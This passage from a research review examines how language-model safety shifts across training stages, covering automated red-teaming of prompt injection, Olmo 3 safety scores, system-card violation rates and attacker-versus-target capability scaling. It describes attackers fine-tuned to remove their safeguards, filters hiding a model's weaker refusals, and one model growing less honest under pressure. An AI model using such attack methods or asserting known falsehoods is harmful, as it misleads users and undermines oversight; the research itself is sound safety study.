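Wen and colleagues tested attackers and targets from different stages of training against each other, using 320 HarmBench prompts. The attacker improved early on, but further gains became harder as the target adapted. They interpret this as the two sides approaching an equilibrium, but it could also mean that the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attacks.

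OpenAI used this approach on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as targets learned to resist an attack and recovered as the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the targets' resistance to separate test attacks rose fairly steadily. When saved versions of the attacker and target were tested against each other, later attackers almost always did better against every version of the target. These results are strong evidence that both sides improved, but they may not apply to attacks that seek harmful content, on which GPT-Red had less training.

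An attacker can also become more successful while using fewer kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues often saw this in early experiments with a single target, and found that training against many targets encouraged more variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect over 12 rounds. In three runs, the variety of attacks on the same goal fell to 61–63% of its original level, while success against a frozen copy of the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Since the target was frozen, this rise shows that the attacker improved. But training against such an attacker exposes the target to a narrower range of failures, so it may remain vulnerable to attacks the attacker no longer uses.

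The quality of successful attacks can fall even as the success rate rises. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76% over three rounds, but the average convincingness rating of its successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The success rate alone would show the target becoming less robust but miss this decline in attack quality.

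## Safety scores by training stage in open and commercial models

Training against an automated attacker adds new safety data in every round, but in ordinary development, much of the later training targets other skills, such as mathematics or following instructions precisely. Outsiders need a checkpoint from each stage to check whether a model stays safe throughout. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, publishes these checkpoints for its open models, while commercial developers mostly publish scores for finished releases.

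### Where Olmo 3's safety data went

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes Ai2's sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the same sequence to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using DPO for the preference training. Its RL stage rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct result in mathematics. For general chat, a language model scores each answer's quality.

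The Olmo team trained two branches this way. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. The safety prompts came from the public datasets CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

| Branch and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT (7B) | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
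| Think, RL | 0 | 104,869 | 0% |
| Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, RL | 0 | 171,950 | 0% |

The zeros mean the RL data had no safety category. The data may still have included a few safety prompts, because some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

The DPO rows probably overstate the amount of safety training. For the Think models, the preferred answer always came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The team wanted pairs that differed in capability, regardless of which answer was safer. If both Qwen models comply with a dangerous request, DPO trains Olmo towards the more capable answer, which may also be the more harmful one. The Instruct data added pairs that a GPT model judged, again mainly for quality.

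The team also left out the KL penalty during RL, so the reward did not penalize the model for moving away from its safety-trained starting point.

### Safety scores after each stage

| Safety score (higher is safer) | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (Olmo 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

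The Think models' scores rose at every stage, including the stage without safety data. Both Instruct models finished two to three points below their SFT checkpoints. The smaller model's score fell during RL and the larger model's fell during DPO. DPO had the highest share of safety prompts, so the amount of safety data doesn't explain when the scores fell.

Some of these differences may be noise. The 7B scores are averages of three runs. On other benchmarks, typical standard deviations between runs ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. If the safety score varies by a similar amount, changes of less than a point mean little.

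The main results give one safety score per model, with no breakdown by benchmark. A two-point fall could come from more harmful answers on one test or from small changes on several. The post-training sections explain why the stages improved reasoning but not why safety changed. The team chose checkpoints mainly by average performance and informal inspection, which may have contributed because it allows safety to fall if other scores rise.

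The largest change came from running RL for longer. The team trained Think 32B for 750 steps, released it, and then continued the same run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the extra training reused the same prompts. The team highlighted gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following and described most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, which doesn't fit a 15-point rise in safety. As in the Constitutional AI snapshots, measured harm changed considerably with more optimisation on fixed data. Without separate results for harmful and harmless prompts, it isn't clear whether Olmo 3.1 became better at recognising danger or just more cautious.

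Comparisons between the two branches are less informative about the effect of RLHF rounds. The Instruct models scored about 20 points higher at most stages, but they started from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, so they had seen both sets of SFT safety examples. They also trained on different kinds of answers.

### An outside audit of the same checkpoints

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on two public sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Every checkpoint received the same prompts and gave one response to each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which played no part in Olmo's training, judged whether the final answer gave substantive help with the request.

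| Unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced almost all of the improvement. DPO then increased the unsafe rate in both branches. RL lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model still gave unsafe answers more often than its SFT checkpoint did, and about twice as often on AILuminate.

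The audit's results only partly match Ai2's own scores. In both, the Instruct model was less safe at the end of training than after SFT. But after DPO, Ai2's score rose slightly in both 7B branches, while the audit found more unsafe answers. From SFT to the end of RL, the Think model appeared to improve on SORRY-Bench and in Ai2's score but get worse on AILuminate. Differences of a point or two on one set of prompts are too small to show whether a later stage helped or hurt. The doubling of the Instruct model's rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate is stronger evidence of a decline in safety.

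Ai2 also released five "RL-Zero" models, which were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. They show more directly what reward training does by itself, because they had no earlier safety training that could wear off.

| RL-Zero model's training task | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% |
| Precise instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixture of all four tasks | 20.2% |
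| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

The general-chat model was more harmful than the base model on both test sets. During training, a judge had rewarded it for the quality of its answers, much as Anthropic rewarded its helpful-only model. The other four models gave fewer unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, but this doesn't show that they had learned to refuse. SORRY-Bench's judge counts an answer as unsafe only if it provides real help, so a model that answers a dangerous question badly also passes. On AILuminate, the mathematics model was slightly worse than the base model, at 39.2%.

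These results are evidence against a general rule that training without safety data makes a model more harmful, or that it has no effect on safety. The effect depends on which prompts the researchers use and, as in the Constitutional AI runs, on what the reward encourages. The five models also differ in their training data, so the figures don't isolate the reward's effect.

Latif and colleagues also tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, after its reasoning training. They used only 30 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless. At each step, their method makes 30 copies of the model with slightly different weights, scores their answers, and moves the original towards the better copies. It also pulls the model back towards its starting weights, which limits the damage to other abilities. The team added a safety instruction to each prompt during training and removed it for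 the tests. The unsafe rate fell, and accuracy in mathematics largely held. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

### Comparisons between commercial releases

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published answers from an early version next to answers from the launch version. The early version had learned to follow instructions, and the launch version had further training to make it helpful and harmless. The comparison showed the combined effect of the further training, but not how much each round contributed.

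Developers now publish more figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares the new model with several predecessors on the same tests. It reports the share of responses that don't violate OpenAI's policies. The violation rates in the table below are 100% minus that share.

| Violation rate | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
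|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Sexual | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
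| Unweighted average | 10.1% | 13.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

The May update reduced violations in seven of the eight categories. After that, rates rose in some categories and fell in others, and the average stopped falling. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher violation rate than the June update in six categories, but OpenAI found a statistically significant difference only for gore and sexual content. OpenAI relies on an additional filter to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users.

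This is about as close as the commercial figures come to a series of rounds. The May and June versions are updates to a named model, and OpenAI tested them without its external filters. But in the card's description of training, OpenAI doesn't say what changed in each update, how much safety data it added, or whether the versions share a pretrained model. The columns are dated releases, and any number of training rounds could lie between them.

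The rates are also much higher than in normal use, because OpenAI built the test from conversations its existing models had handled badly. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations representative of ordinary use to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

Results from live use can also contradict the tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, where an automated user adapts to the model's replies, the share of the model's messages that violated policy rose from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a significant regression, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. It planned to investigate the discrepancy.

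OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a clearer improvement. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Resistance to prompt injection through outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI had trained Astra against the kind of automated attacker used in this test, so the figure partly measures resistance to a type of attack the model had already seen in training.

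Astra also did better against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the training attackers. This is stronger evidence that the robustness extends to new attacks, but it doesn't show what an extra round of safety training contributes, because OpenAI also changed other parts of training. It credits alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, along with new training techniques for robustness.

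Newer releases can also be worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert statements it could otherwise identify as false. Dishonesty is a different behaviour from assisting with dangerous requests, but this result is another reason not to assume that each new version is safer.

### Why releases are weak evidence about rounds

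OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Developers also replace tests once most models pass them. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted the StrongREJECT benchmark and removed the prompts on which all its models had been consistently safe. Such filtering lowers scores and widens the gaps between them, even when the models stay the same. Suppose one model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and another on 30, and both always pass the same 900. They score 98% and 97% on the full test, but 80% and 70% on the remaining 100 prompts.

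GPT-5.2 Instant did worse on the filtered test than GPT-5.1 Instant, but better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the apparent errors to its grader.

The choice of prompts can favour the newer model too. The fixed jailbreak test in the GPT-6 Astra card contains attacks that automated attackers had designed to work on earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI points out, those models are expected to score lower. To test whether the newer model's robustness generalised, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it hadn't used in training. Meta's retests of previously successful prompts also favoured newer models.

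A developer can block harmful answers by changing external filters, without altering the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so attacks on those topics would test Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Red-team success rates could therefore be very different for the two products without any difference in training.

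Filters can also hide a decline in a model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, unlike pre-release versions of earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them throughout, so tests of the product alone would have missed the problem.

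SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The updated version without external classifiers refused every request in the benchmark. This resembles a single cycle of red teaming and repair, and the perfect score shows only that OpenAI fixed a known weakness.

Many recent models can reason before answering or reply immediately. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, using the same weights for both modes at each size. Reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When they compared only prompts that both modes had answered, the increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at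 the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, so those figures don't describe the same models at higher settings.

**The pretrained model changes.** A new base model can be more or less harmful than its predecessor before safety training begins, as with Llama 1 and Llama 2. A more capable model may also be harder to trick, and a 2025 study measured how strongly attack success depends on the attacker's abilities relative to the target's.

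### The capability gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their safeguards. A judge that took no part in the attacks decided whether they had succeeded.

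The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. For each target, the relationship had roughly this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × capability gap

Here p is the attack success rate, and the gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. The constants a and b differ between targets, partly because developers apply different amounts of safety training.

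A hypothetical example shows how this affects comparisons between releases. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.5, so that p is 50% when the attacker and the target are equally capable. If the developer then switches to a better pretrained model, the gap falls to −1, and a and b stay the same, p drops to 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. Attack success has fallen by almost two-thirds without any additional safety data, so the developer would be wrong to credit the latest round of safety training.

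Comparing the two releases therefore combines the effects of safety training and general capability, even if both face the same attackers. The team predicts that human red-teamers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will succeed less often against future models. They extrapolated this from attacks by language models and represented a human attacker as a fixed score on MMLU-Pro.

Four early Llama models, including the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, were much harder to attack than expected from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues attributed this robustness to heavy safety tuning and excluded the four models when fitting the overall trend for targets. Later Llama models were more capable but didn't keep this advantage. More capable models may also have received more safety training, but the researchers couldn't precisely separate its effect from that of capability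 because developers don't publish how much computing power they use for it.
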